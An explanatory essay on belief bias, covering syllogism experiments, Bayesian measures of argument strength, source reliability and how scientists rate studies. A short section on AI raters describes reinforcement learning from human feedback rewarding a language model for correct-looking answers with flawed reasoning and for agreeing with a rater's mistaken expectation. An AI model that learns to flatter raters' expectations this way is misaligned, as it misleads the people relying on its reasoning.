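# Belief bias: judging an argument by how plausible its conclusion seems

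## What belief bias is and the terms needed to describe it

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument as better or worse because its conclusion seems true or false. Psychologists have studied it mostly with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. A much-used example runs:

> All flowers have petals.
> All roses have petals.
> Therefore, all roses are flowers.

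Many people accept this argument, but its conclusion does not follow from its premises. According to the premises, flowers and roses both have petals, but roses could still be some other kind of thing with petals. The conclusion would follow if the first premise were reversed to "everything with petals is a flower", but that is a different claim.

The fault is easier to see if we keep the pattern and change the content. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) uses water in place of petals: "All flowers need water; humans need water; therefore humans are flowers." Both premises are true, but the conclusion is obviously false. So the pattern "all A are B; all C are B; therefore all C are A" does not guarantee a true conclusion, even when the premises are true. The argument about roses has the same pattern.

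Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, tested how much of the roses problem's appeal comes from its conclusion. They gave the problem to French-speaking university students, who were told to suppose that all the premises were true and to circle "yes" only if the conclusion followed unequivocally. A separate group received the same problems with an invented word in place of the familiar one, so that the roses problem ended "pennes are flowers", a claim nobody has an opinion about. The questionnaire included a second problem of the same pattern, which concluded from the fact that automobiles need oil that they have motors. On average, students accepted 1.23 of the two conclusions (about 62%) when they were believable and 0.86 (about 43%) when they were neutral.

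Belief therefore added about 19 percentage points to a mistake that many students made anyway. Kosourikhina and Handley cite even higher rates for a closely related pattern, "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", which people endorsed about 60 to 70% of the time when the content was abstract. They consider several explanations. For instance, people may approve any argument whose conclusion repeats the terms of its premises, or they may picture only the cases where P and Q occur together. Neither habit depends on whether people believe the conclusion.

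For this reason, one person's acceptance of one bad argument is weak evidence of belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect as a comparison: people endorse syllogisms with believable conclusions at a higher rate than structurally identical ones with unbelievable conclusions. The scoring rule in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* applies the same idea to individuals. It pairs each problem in which logic and belief conflict with one in which they agree, and it counts a response as biased only if the person gets the conflicting problem wrong and its partner right. Someone who accepts the bad argument for "roses are flowers" but rejects the matching one for "humans are flowers" is probably judging by the conclusion, while someone who accepts both is bad at this kind of logic.

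Belief bias can also lead people to reject a good argument because they find its conclusion implausible. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested for both errors by using good and bad arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and this design became the standard for later work.

### Following, supporting and being true

Someone judging the roses argument could be answering any of three questions: whether the conclusion follows from the premises (it doesn't), how much the argument supports the conclusion (a fair amount), and whether the conclusion is true (it is).

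*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity is a property of the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. Another of Markovits and Nantel's problems is an example: everything that people smoke is good for their health; people smoke cigarettes; therefore cigarettes are good for people's health. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. The cigarette argument is unsound because its first premise is false.

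A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an argument with a true conclusion can still be invalid or have false premises. Much of the trouble with belief bias starts with this difference. A claim may be true even if someone argued badly for it, and knowing that it is true does not make the argument any better.

People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked, without noticing. The psychologist Mary Henle suggested in 1962 that errors of this sort can come from misunderstanding the task. On her account, students who accept the roses argument may be correctly reporting that roses are flowers. To test this, Markovits and Nantel gave two further groups only the premises and asked them to write the conclusion themselves, which nobody can do while ignoring the premises. They counted how many of eight answers fell on the side that belief would favour. When students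 judged a printed conclusion, the count rose from 2.36 with invented words to 3.05 with familiar ones. When they wrote their own, it rose from 2.39 to 3.89. The effect was, if anything, larger where the misunderstanding was hardest to make, so Henle's explanation cannot fully account for it. Misunderstanding remains a concern where instructions are looser than these, as most are.

### Support, and the odds form of Bayes' rule

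An argument is either valid or not, and few arguments outside logic and mathematics are valid. When a doctor infers a diagnosis from a test result, or a historian infers a motive from a letter, the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it, so describing these arguments requires probabilities.

The prior is the probability that a person gives a conclusion before hearing the argument, or how plausible it already seems. The posterior is the probability they give it after taking the argument into account. The likelihood ratio, which links the two, is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way and should not change the person's mind. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. A ratio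 below 1 means the evidence counts against the conclusion.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, joins the three. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 on winning, whose chance of winning is 7 in 12. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

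**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a judge knows only that a penne, the invented word used earlier, is a living thing. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a flower, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that pennes have petals. She accepts the first premise, that all flowers have petals, so if a penne is a flower, it certainly has them. If it is some other living thing, suppose the chance of petals is 1 in 20. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/20, or 20. Her posterior odds are 1/4 × 20 = 5, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

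So she is right to go from thinking the conclusion unlikely to thinking it likely, even though the argument is invalid. In the version about water, a penne needs water if it is a flower, but it almost certainly needs water if it is any other living thing too. The likelihood ratio is therefore very close to 1, and she should stay at about 20%. Both arguments have the same invalid form, but the first gives real support to its conclusion and the second gives almost none. Someone who judges only validity will miss this difference. Kosourikhina and Handley mention a similar explanation of the errors, which is that people may draw some invalid inferences because the premises make the conclusion probable without entailing it.

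Validity is a limiting case of the same scheme. If an argument is valid and its premises are certain, the conclusion cannot be false, so the probability of those premises given a false conclusion is zero. The likelihood ratio then has no upper limit. In practice premises are rarely certain, and any doubt about them carries over to the conclusion of a valid argument.

"Support" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses "degree of support" for the posterior, which is the probability of the conclusion given the evidence and everything already known. That usage is respectable, but it counts confidence the judge already had as support from the argument. Someone who has always known that roses are flowers is nearly certain of it both before and after reading the syllogism. The likelihood ratio measures only the support that the argument adds. People with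 different priors can also often agree on it. They need to agree only on how common petals are among flowers and among other living things, not on what a penne is.

These terms allow a more general account of the bias than the one built on syllogisms. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues object in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that the traditional notion treats people as either logical or misled by their beliefs, a contrast that probabilistic theories of reasoning do not need. They have a point, since Bayes' rule requires a prior. But the prior should enter the calculation only once, when it is multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A judge whose prior affects her posterior is following the rule. If she rates an argument as stronger merely because she already agreed with its conclusion, she has let the prior affect the likelihood ratio as well, and so counted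 it twice.

### Raters of AI answers

Which question a judge answers matters in training AI systems. A rater is a person, or another AI model, whose verdicts on a system's answers developers use to evaluate or train that system. In a common arrangement, the rater reads a question and two answers from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model, over many rounds, towards answers that earn a high predicted score. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see only a small sample of what the language model writes, and the reward model scores the rest in their place, so a habit in the raters' verdicts can affect many answers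 that no rater reads.

Suppose the developer wants to reward good reasoning, but the rater approves a worked solution because it ends with the number she expected. If a step in the middle is wrong, the solution has the right answer but flawed reasoning, like the roses syllogism. The rater has judged whether the answer is true, but the developer records her approval as a judgement of the reasoning, so training rewards the faulty step along with the correct number. For the same reason, a careful argument for a surprising result earns less reward. If the rater's expectation is wrong, the language model is rewarded for agreeing with her.

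A rater's background knowledge can be useful. When a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the developer mostly needs to know whether the figure is right, and a rater who already knows it is the best judge available. The harm comes when a developer asks raters to judge an argument and they instead judge how plausible its conclusion is. Studies of people judging AI answers have begun to examine how often raters do this.

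### Why belief bias is not motivated reasoning

Belief bias is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want. The usual explanation of motivated reasoning assumes that people defend their cherished beliefs because they feel good when something affirms those beliefs and bad when something threatens them (*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*). If so, the distortion should grow with a person's stake in the matter. Trippas and colleagues cite as an example an older study of religious belief, in which people sometimes believed more intensely after seeing contrary evidence.

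Trippas and colleagues consider belief bias notable because it appears even with beliefs of no particular importance to the person reasoning, such as the belief that roses are flowers. The students in Quebec had nothing to defend when they judged whether automobiles have motors, but their beliefs still swayed them. Trippas and colleagues also point out that syllogisms have a clear standard of correctness, which disputes about religion or politics seldom have. They suggest that a good account of belief bias would be a foundation for understanding motivated bias.

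Belief bias and motivated reasoning can occur together. A partisan who reads a weak argument for her own side finds the conclusion both plausible and welcome, and we cannot tell from her verdict alone which of these swayed her. But the remedies differ. An organisation worried about motivated reasoning can choose judges with no interest in the outcome. This does little against belief bias, though, because even disinterested judges have expectations, which are enough to produce the bias.

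## How far an argument should move you and how sure you should end up

A good argument for a claim you find absurd may leave you still doubting it, while a weak argument for something you already believed leaves you about as sure as before. If someone then asks how strong each argument was, you could report how sure you ended up or how far the argument moved you. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, call the first quantity conviction (the posterior) and the second force (the degree of change). They name the likelihood ratio as one way of measuring force, so force is close to what "support" means here.

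Hahn and Oaksford propose Bayesian probability as a standard for everyday arguments, most of which are logically invalid. They continued this work in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), which addresses why an argument form that textbooks list as a fallacy can be weak with one content and strong with another. Separating an argument's validity from how much it changes belief also helps with an old puzzle about valid arguments. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, yet it changes nobody's degree of belief and so has no force. Other valid arguments can have a lot of force. Someone who learns that it is raining in Cardiff can validly conclude that it is raining in Cardiff or in London, which she may have thought quite unlikely a moment earlier.

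### Two claims and two arguments

Suppose a judge gives a plausible claim a prior of 0.90 and then hears a weak argument for it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Her prior odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 1.2, which gives 10.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.915.

She gives a second, implausible claim a prior of 0.05 and hears a strong argument for it, with a likelihood ratio of 20. Her prior odds are 1 to 19, so her posterior odds are 20 to 19 and her posterior is about 0.51.

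The weak argument comes first if she ranks the two by how sure she ends up of their conclusions (0.915 against 0.51), but the strong one comes first if she ranks them by how far they should move her (20 against 1.2). Both calculations are correct, and she is right to be surer of the plausible claim. She goes wrong only if she uses her posteriors to say which argument is better, because she was already 0.90 sure of the plausible claim before she heard any argument for it. Her answer would then look exactly like belief bias, even though she had weighed both pieces of evidence correctly.

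How far an argument should move you and how sure you should end up usually go together, since strong evidence tends to leave a claim probable. They differ most when the claim was already very likely or very unlikely before the evidence. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*. A man in his fifties who tests positive in a screening test for prostate cancer probably still does not have it, although the result makes the diagnosis more likely. A forecast of an unusually mild winter makes snow in Helsinki less likely, but it remains very likely.

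They also describe a case that requires no background knowledge. A set of figures contains 12 white circles, 12 black circles, 20 white triangles and 4 black triangles. Someone draws a figure at random and reveals that it is a circle. The hypotheses that it is white and that it is black now have the same posterior, 0.50. But the evidence supports black, which rose from 0.33, and counts against white, which fell from 0.67. The likelihood ratio is 2 for black and one half for white.

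### Carnap's two senses of confirmation

Philosophers had drawn this distinction earlier, in discussing what it means for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. In the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), Rudolf Carnap gave "confirmation" two senses, firmness and increase in firmness. Firmness is how "probable the hypothesis H is on the basis of the evidence E" (quoted in Fitelson, *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*). Increase in firmness is how much new evidence raises that probability. Firmness corresponds to Hahn and Oaksford's conviction, and increase in firmness corresponds to their force.

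Almost all of Carnap's book is about firmness, but Fitelson notes that Carnap tended to shift between firmness and increase in firmness in his early work. One of Carnap's rules for assigning probabilities gave equal weight to every complete description of a small world. With three balls, each either red or white, there are eight possible descriptions, so each gets a probability of 1/8. Someone who draws two red balls has two descriptions left, red-red-red and red-red-white. They are equally probable, so the chance that the third ball is red is 1/2, just as it was at the start.

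Carnap rejected this rule because it would never let past experience influence expectations. Fitelson finds that a strange objection to a measure of firmness. The rule does give a probability for a third red ball, but earlier red draws don't raise it. Carnap's next rule gave equal weight to each possible number of red balls (none, one, two or three) and divided each number's weight among its possible arrangements. Under that rule, two red draws raise the probability of a third from 1/2 to 3/4.

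Others besides Carnap have confused the two senses. Vincenzo Crupi's entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon calling the distinction "extremely fundamental" but "sometimes unnoticed". Crupi also takes a case from Dawes (2001) that shows what can go wrong. A psychiatrist is assessing a father suspected of abusing his child. He says that a report of abuse from the child confirms the father's guilt, and that the absence of a report does too, because violence has frightened the child into denial.

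An example with invented numbers shows how he could come to think so. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.80, and the child would report abuse with probability 0.7 if the father were guilty and 0.1 if he were innocent. A report raises the probability of guilt to about 0.97, and the absence of a report lowers it to about 0.57. Guilt remains more likely than not in both cases, so both outcomes confirm it in the firmness sense. But they cannot both increase its probability, because if a report would raise it, the lack of one must lower it. The psychiatrist is mistaking confidence he already had for confidence he gained from the child's answer.

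Still, there is a case for firmness, which John Maynard Keynes, among others, defended. If evidence makes a claim probable, it makes everything that follows from that claim at least as probable, so firmness carries over from a claim to its consequences. An increase in probability does not always carry over. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. Anyone who equates support with an increase in probability therefore has to accept that evidence can support a claim without supporting something the claim entails. That is a little odd, but it seems less bad than agreeing with the psychiatrist.

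### Measuring the change

Change in probability can itself be measured in several ways, and the choice affects what counts as belief bias. Crupi compares four measures:

- The difference is the posterior minus the prior. *Comments and Criticism* (2000), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, calls it the most standard measure.
- The probability ratio is the posterior divided by the prior.
- The relative distance, for evidence in a claim's favour, is the difference divided by one minus the prior. It gives the share of the remaining doubt that the argument removes.
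- The likelihood ratio is the multiplier in Bayes' rule.

Philosophers usually take logarithms of the two ratios, which does not change how the ratios rank arguments. The table applies all four measures to one argument, with a likelihood ratio of 20, heard by people with different priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Probability ratio | Relative distance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
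| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 16.8 | 0.16 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 10.3 | 0.49 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 4.2 | 0.79 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 20 |

Only the likelihood ratio is the same whatever the starting belief. On the difference measure, the argument adds 0.46 for the person who starts at 0.05 but only 0.09 for the person who starts at 0.90, whose belief can rise by at most 0.10. On that measure, someone who already believes the claim should see less support in the argument than this doubter does. Belief bias has the opposite effect, so a person who judged support by the difference and still favoured believable conclusions would be further from the correct answer than one who used the likelihood ratio.

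This does not hold for every pair of priors. The difference is small when the prior is near 0 or 1 and largest in between. For a likelihood ratio of r, it peaks at a prior of 1/(1+√r), which is about 0.18 when r is 20. Someone who starts at 0.01 gains only 0.16, less than someone who starts at 0.50. So among people whose priors are below the peak, those who find the claim more plausible should see more support in the argument, even on the difference measure.

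The relative distance is even more awkward, because it always increases with the prior. For the same argument, it should be 0.49 for the doubter, whose prior is 0.05, and 0.94 for the believer, whose prior is 0.90. People who judged support perfectly by this measure would therefore rate arguments for plausible claims as stronger, and a psychologist who compared their ratings with the likelihood ratio would conclude that they were biased.

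In the example of the two claims, all four measures rank the strong argument for the implausible claim higher, so the choice of measure makes no difference. It would matter if the argument for the plausible claim had a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1.2. That argument's relative distance would then be 0.64, higher than the 0.49 of the argument for the implausible claim, whose likelihood ratio is 20.

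Fitelson requires a measure of support to reach its maximum whenever the evidence entails the claim. The difference fails this test, because a conclusive proof of a claim that starts at 0.90 can add only 0.10, while the inconclusive argument for the implausible claim adds 0.46. The likelihood ratio passes because it is infinite for any proof. But the relative distance passes too, because a proof removes all the remaining doubt and so always scores the maximum of 1.

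A better test here is what Crupi calls modularity. Suppose the claim that starts at 0.05 gets two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. They are independent: once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. The first raises the claim to 0.51 and the second raises it to about 0.95. Measured by relative distance, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.91, and they would swap scores if we heard them in the opposite order. Measured by likelihood ratio, each scores 20 in either order. Crupi reports a theorem that, given two basic assumptions about confirmation, modularity holds only for the likelihood ratio and measures that always rank arguments in the same order as it does.

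Modularity matters here because a measure on which prior confidence legitimately changes the worth of new evidence cannot separate belief bias from correct judgement.

Philosophers have not settled which measure of support is best in general. Roche reports in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that Zalabardo (2009) set three conditions of adequacy and argued that the likelihood ratio met them all, while three rivals did not. Those rivals did not include relative distance, which Crupi and Katya Tentori defend. Among measures that meet the same two assumptions, only relative distance measures preserve two features of deductive logic. One is contraposition, which means that evidence favouring a claim supports it exactly as much as the claim's being false would support the evidence's being false. Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest that different measures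 may capture different, complementary notions of support. They may well be right, but anyone testing for belief bias still has to say which notion the judges were supposed to apply.

### Can people with different priors agree about an argument?

Hahn and Oaksford argue that people with different priors can end up with different convictions and still agree on the relative strength of arguments, so strength is not just a matter of taste. Suppose a doubter gives a claim a probability of 0.05, a believer gives it 0.90, and each considers two arguments for it, with likelihood ratios of 20 and 1.2. The stronger argument alone would take the doubter to 0.51 and the believer to 0.99. The weaker one alone would take them to 0.06 and 0.915. Their final probabilities are far apart, but both rank the arguments in the same order. Hahn and Oaksford say that if two rational people rank the arguments differently,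 they must differ in their likelihood ratios, not only in their priors for the claim.

For arguments about a single claim, this agreement does not depend on using the likelihood ratio as the measure. From the same prior, a higher likelihood ratio always produces a higher posterior, so each person would rank the arguments the same way by her posteriors. The choice of measure matters when we compare arguments for different claims, as experiments on belief bias usually do, or one person's rating with another's.

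But the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, which is part of the likelihood ratio, is less simple than it looks, because most claims can be false in several ways. For example, we can suppose that the invented pennes from earlier, which are living things of some unknown kind, must be flowers, shrubs or animals. All flowers have petals, one shrub in four has them, and no animal does. All shrubs have bark, and no flower or animal does.

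Two judges accept all of this, and both give a probability of 0.20 to pennes being flowers. They differ only in how they divide the other 0.80 between shrubs and animals. Anna gives 0.16 to shrubs and 0.64 to animals, while Ben gives 0.72 to shrubs and 0.08 to animals. Two arguments could be made that pennes are flowers, one from the fact that they have petals and the other from the fact that they have no bark.

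For Anna, the probability that something other than a flower has petals is 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/20, so the argument from petals has a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability that it has no bark is 4/5, so the argument from bark has a ratio of only 1.25. For Ben, these probabilities are 9/10 × 1/4, or 0.225, and 1/10, so the ratios are about 4.4 for petals and 10 for bark. Anna therefore thinks the argument from petals is much better, while Ben prefers the argument from bark.

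Anna's and Ben's likelihood ratios do differ, so this does not strictly refute Hahn and Oaksford. But Hahn and Oaksford also say that such people must disagree about "properties of the reasons themselves", which suggests a disagreement about the evidence. Anna and Ben agree about how common petals and bark are in each kind of living thing, and even about how likely the conclusion is. Their likelihood ratios differ only because they disagree about how plausible the alternatives are.

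So the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior for the claim, but it can depend on other prior beliefs. If Anna raised her probability for flowers from 0.20 to 0.90 and kept shrubs and animals in the same proportion, her ratios would stay at 20 and 1.25. In practice, people who disagree about a claim often disagree about its rivals too, so two raters can differ on an argument's strength without either being biased. An experimenter can limit the problem by naming a single rival. Anna and Ben both get a ratio of 4 when asked only how far petals favour flowers over shrubs.

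### What Bayesians mean by "strength"

Hahn and Oaksford distinguish force from conviction, but they do not consistently reserve "strength" for force. Earlier in the same paper, they analyse arguments from ignorance, which infer a claim from the lack of evidence against it, as in "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." In their more serious example, the positive argument is that a drug is toxic because a test found toxic effects, and the negative argument is that it is not toxic because the test found none. They define the strength of each argument as the posterior probability of its conclusion, meaning the probability that the drug is toxic given a positive result, or that it is not toxic given a negative one.

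They argue that positive arguments are stronger than negative ones for a wide range of clinical and psychological tests. But on their definition of strength, which argument is stronger can depend on the prior as well as the test. Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. If half of all drugs are toxic, the positive argument has a strength of 0.93 and the negative argument 0.76, as they would expect. If only a tenth are toxic, the strengths are 0.61 and 0.97, so the negative argument is stronger. Measured by the likelihood ratio, the positive argument is stronger whatever the prior, at 14 against about 3.2.

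Hahn and Oaksford's explanation of the ghost argument shows the same ambiguity. They consider the argument weak partly because our methods would be poor at detecting ghosts, which concerns its force, and partly because we already thought ghosts unlikely, which concerns our conviction. In an experiment on belief bias, marking down an argument for the second reason would count as belief bias.

Other Bayesians disagree in a similar way. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, treats judging how convincing an argument is as judging how likely its claim is to be true given the evidence, which is the posterior. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, hold that an argument's strength depends entirely on how far evidence for its premises counts as evidence for its conclusion. By contrast, a measure by Niki Pfeifer gives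 an argument a better score if its premises fix the probability of the conclusion precisely and make that probability high. Eva and Hartmann object that such a measure describes a person's beliefs at one moment and leaves out how learning the premises would change them.

These differences affect how psychologists interpret their results. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a 2005 experiment in which 73 participants rated positive and negative arguments from more and less reliable sources. The researchers also varied how strongly someone already believed the claim, and this affected the ratings. The article treats this as reasonable, because prior belief should influence how convinced a person becomes. That is correct about conviction, but if the participants were rating the arguments' force, the same influence would be a sign of belief bias. We cannot tell from the direction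 of the effect alone which they were rating.

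## When it is reasonable to let the conclusion count

Suppose an engineer calculates that a single house uses more electricity than all of France. You can tell without checking his working that he made a mistake or started from a wrong figure. The implausibility of his conclusion is a good reason to distrust his argument, so letting belief affect a rating is not always an error. Whether it is an error depends on what the person is rating.

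### Soundness

A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so nobody should be more confident that an argument is sound than that its conclusion is true. If you think a conclusion has a 5% chance of being true, you can't consistently give the argument for it a 10% chance of being sound.

Suppose a judge gives an argument a 0.6 probability of being sound and its conclusion a 0.75 probability of being true. Out of 100 such arguments, she expects 60 to be sound, 15 to be unsound but have true conclusions, and 25 to have false conclusions. If she learns that the conclusion is true, she can rule out the last 25. Of the 75 that remain, 60 are sound, so her confidence that the argument is sound should rise to 0.8. If she learns instead that the conclusion is false, her confidence should fall to zero.

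When an experimenter asks how good an argument is, people who take "good" to mean "sound" should give higher ratings to arguments with believable conclusions. This is probably the best defence of belief effects in studies with loosely worded questions.

But learning that the conclusion is true also raises the probability of a right answer with flawed reasoning, from 0.15 to 0.20 in the example. If the same probabilities held for worked solutions and a rater approved every one with a correct answer, a fifth of the approved solutions would have flawed reasoning.

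The limit on confidence also has to change as the judge learns more. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a 5% chance of being true and a new proof of it a 3% chance of being sound. She checks the proof and finds no error. If she would pass 95% of sound proofs and 5% of unsound ones, the proof's chance of being sound rises to 37% and the conjecture's chance of being true rises to 38%. The first figure is still below the second, as it must be. If she had capped the proof's chance of being sound at her original 5%, no proof could ever have changed her mind.

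None of this applies to validity, since a valid argument, like the earlier one about cigarettes, can have a false conclusion. When an experimenter tells people to suppose that the premises are true, whether the conclusion is actually true makes no difference to the right answer.

A false conclusion proves an argument invalid if the premises are true. All flowers need water and so do humans, so someone who rejects "therefore humans are flowers" because humans plainly aren't flowers is reasoning well. But she has now seen this pattern fail, so she should also reject the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and so do roses, even though its conclusion is true.

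### Trust in the source

People learn much of what they believe from others, so they often have to judge who is making an argument as well as what it says. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe a Bayesian way to do this. In their model, a source's report depends on whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, and the two are independent before the report arrives. They average over whether the source is reliable to combine source and message into a single likelihood ratio.

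Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be reliable or a coin-flipper. A reliable stranger always asserts a true claim and never a false one. A coin-flipper asserts a claim half the time, whether or not it is true. The chance that the stranger asserts a claim is therefore 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false, so his assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Suppose a judge thinks a speaker is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing by flipping a coin. When he asserts a claim, how reliable she should think he is depends on how probable she found the claim beforehand. If she gave it a probability of 0.9, she should now think him reliable with probability 0.64. If she gave it 0.1, she should think him reliable with probability 0.17. This is reasonable, because a person who says something improbable is more likely to be guessing. But in both cases he is three times as likely to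 assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio already allows for the chance that he flipped a coin.

Using the new level of trust to reweigh the same assertion would be a mistake. A doubter who replaces 0.5 with 0.17 in the calculation gets a likelihood ratio of 1.4, while a believer who uses 0.64 gets 4.6.

| | Prior 0.9 | Prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is reliable, after the assertion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
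| Likelihood ratio of the assertion | 3 | 3 |
| Correct posterior | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio with the prior counted twice | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Posterior with the prior counted twice | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Both judges have counted the prior twice. They used it to revise their trust in the stranger, used that trust to weigh the assertion, and then multiplied by the prior again. As a result, the same assertion seems more than three times as strong to the believer as to the doubter, which is belief bias. If the stranger then asserts something unrelated, however, the believer should use 4.6 and the doubter 1.4 as the ratio for that second claim.

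People seem to combine source and content roughly as they should under the model. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students (in their last two years of school) short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He has read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Their ratings were higher for the better source and for more evidence, and especially high for both together, as the model predicted. But the students could tell a scientific journal from a junk email without knowing whether the drug was safe. It is harder to judge a source fairly when the only sign that it is unreliable is that you disagree with it.

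### Scientists judging studies

Readers of research have this problem when a study reports a result they don't believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested whether scientists rate a study higher when they agree with its findings. His first experiment used advanced graduate students in the sciences. According to MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in the students, then showed them studies of low or high quality. They rated studies higher when the results agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong.

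His second study was a postal survey about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to receive information without using the senses. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study such abilities, and 131 sceptics. Replies came from 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (about 39).

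Each respondent evaluated an invented report of an experiment in which one person tried to send information to another by telepathy. The report described good or bad methods (for randomising, for instance, or for keeping sender and receiver apart) and positive or negative results. Respondents answered nine questions on seven-point scales, and gave better ratings when the results matched their beliefs. The effect was larger among sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. MacCoun reports the difference without mentioning this.

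There is a good argument that some effect of this kind is rational. Well-run studies get the right result more often than badly run ones, so a result that is probably wrong is evidence of a bad study. Suppose half of all studies are good, and that good ones get the right result 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. A sceptic who gives ESP a 5% chance of being real should, going by the result alone, give a positive study a 22% chance of being good and a negative one 63%. For a milder sceptic, who gives ESP a 30% chance, the figures are 40% and 57%. So strong beliefs should produce a larger gap between the ratings of positive and negative studies than weak ones, as they did among Koehler's graduate students.

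Citing Koehler, MacCoun says a Bayesian would accept this defence only if the judge soundly estimates how well the evidence distinguishes a true hypothesis from a false one, and then combines that estimate coherently with her prior. She fails this condition if she rates a study lower because of its result and then discounts the result because of that low rating, as the judges who heard the stranger did.

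Another difficulty for this defence is that Koehler's respondents could read about the study's methods, so they didn't have to guess its quality from its result. Once a reader knows exactly how the experimenters randomised, she learns nothing more from the result about whether that method was good. The result is evidence only about what the description leaves out, such as fraud or a mistake in carrying out the procedure. The defence therefore works better for ratings of a study's overall trustworthiness than for ratings of the methods it describes.

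Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose prediction came true rated the methodology more highly. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) found that beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates, but only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results. Expertise apparently helped them spot a weak experiment but did not make them less inclined to favour results they expected.

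### Checking only what you doubt

Koehler thought ratings differ because scientists tend to presume that a study was properly conducted when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical only when they don't. Kaplan (2009) summarises this explanation in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*.

Kaplan saw something similar in interviews with ten students who had taken a statistics course. She showed them a medical trial, a diet study and an ESP experiment. No student brought up the design of the first two studies unprompted, but many looked for faults in the third. Several who disbelieved in ESP objected that receivers chose from only four targets, and one wanted 30. Kaplan calculates that with 30 targets and 450 trials, a success rate of 6% would have been just as statistically significant. Some students had said they would need 45% or more to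 be convinced, so the change would probably not have satisfied them.

When time is short, it makes sense to check surprising results more closely, because they are more often mistaken. But this can mislead a judge who later compares arguments she has checked with arguments she hasn't. MacCoun describes an experiment by Mahoney (1977) in which reviewers read manuscripts with identical methods but different results. The manuscripts happened to contain a technically important typographical error, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice it. They were right to object, but a reviewer who liked the results and found no error had learned less about the paper than he might have supposed, because he had probably not looked as hard.

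### Standards of proof

A judge who must accept or reject a claim needs a threshold probability for accepting it. MacCoun's formula sets this threshold at the harm of wrongly accepting the claim, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

With that threshold, she would accept the plausible claim from the previous section, which a weak argument left at 0.915, and reject the implausible one, which a much stronger argument raised to 0.51. Both decisions are reasonable if she has to act on the claims, but they would look like belief bias to anyone who thought she was judging the arguments.

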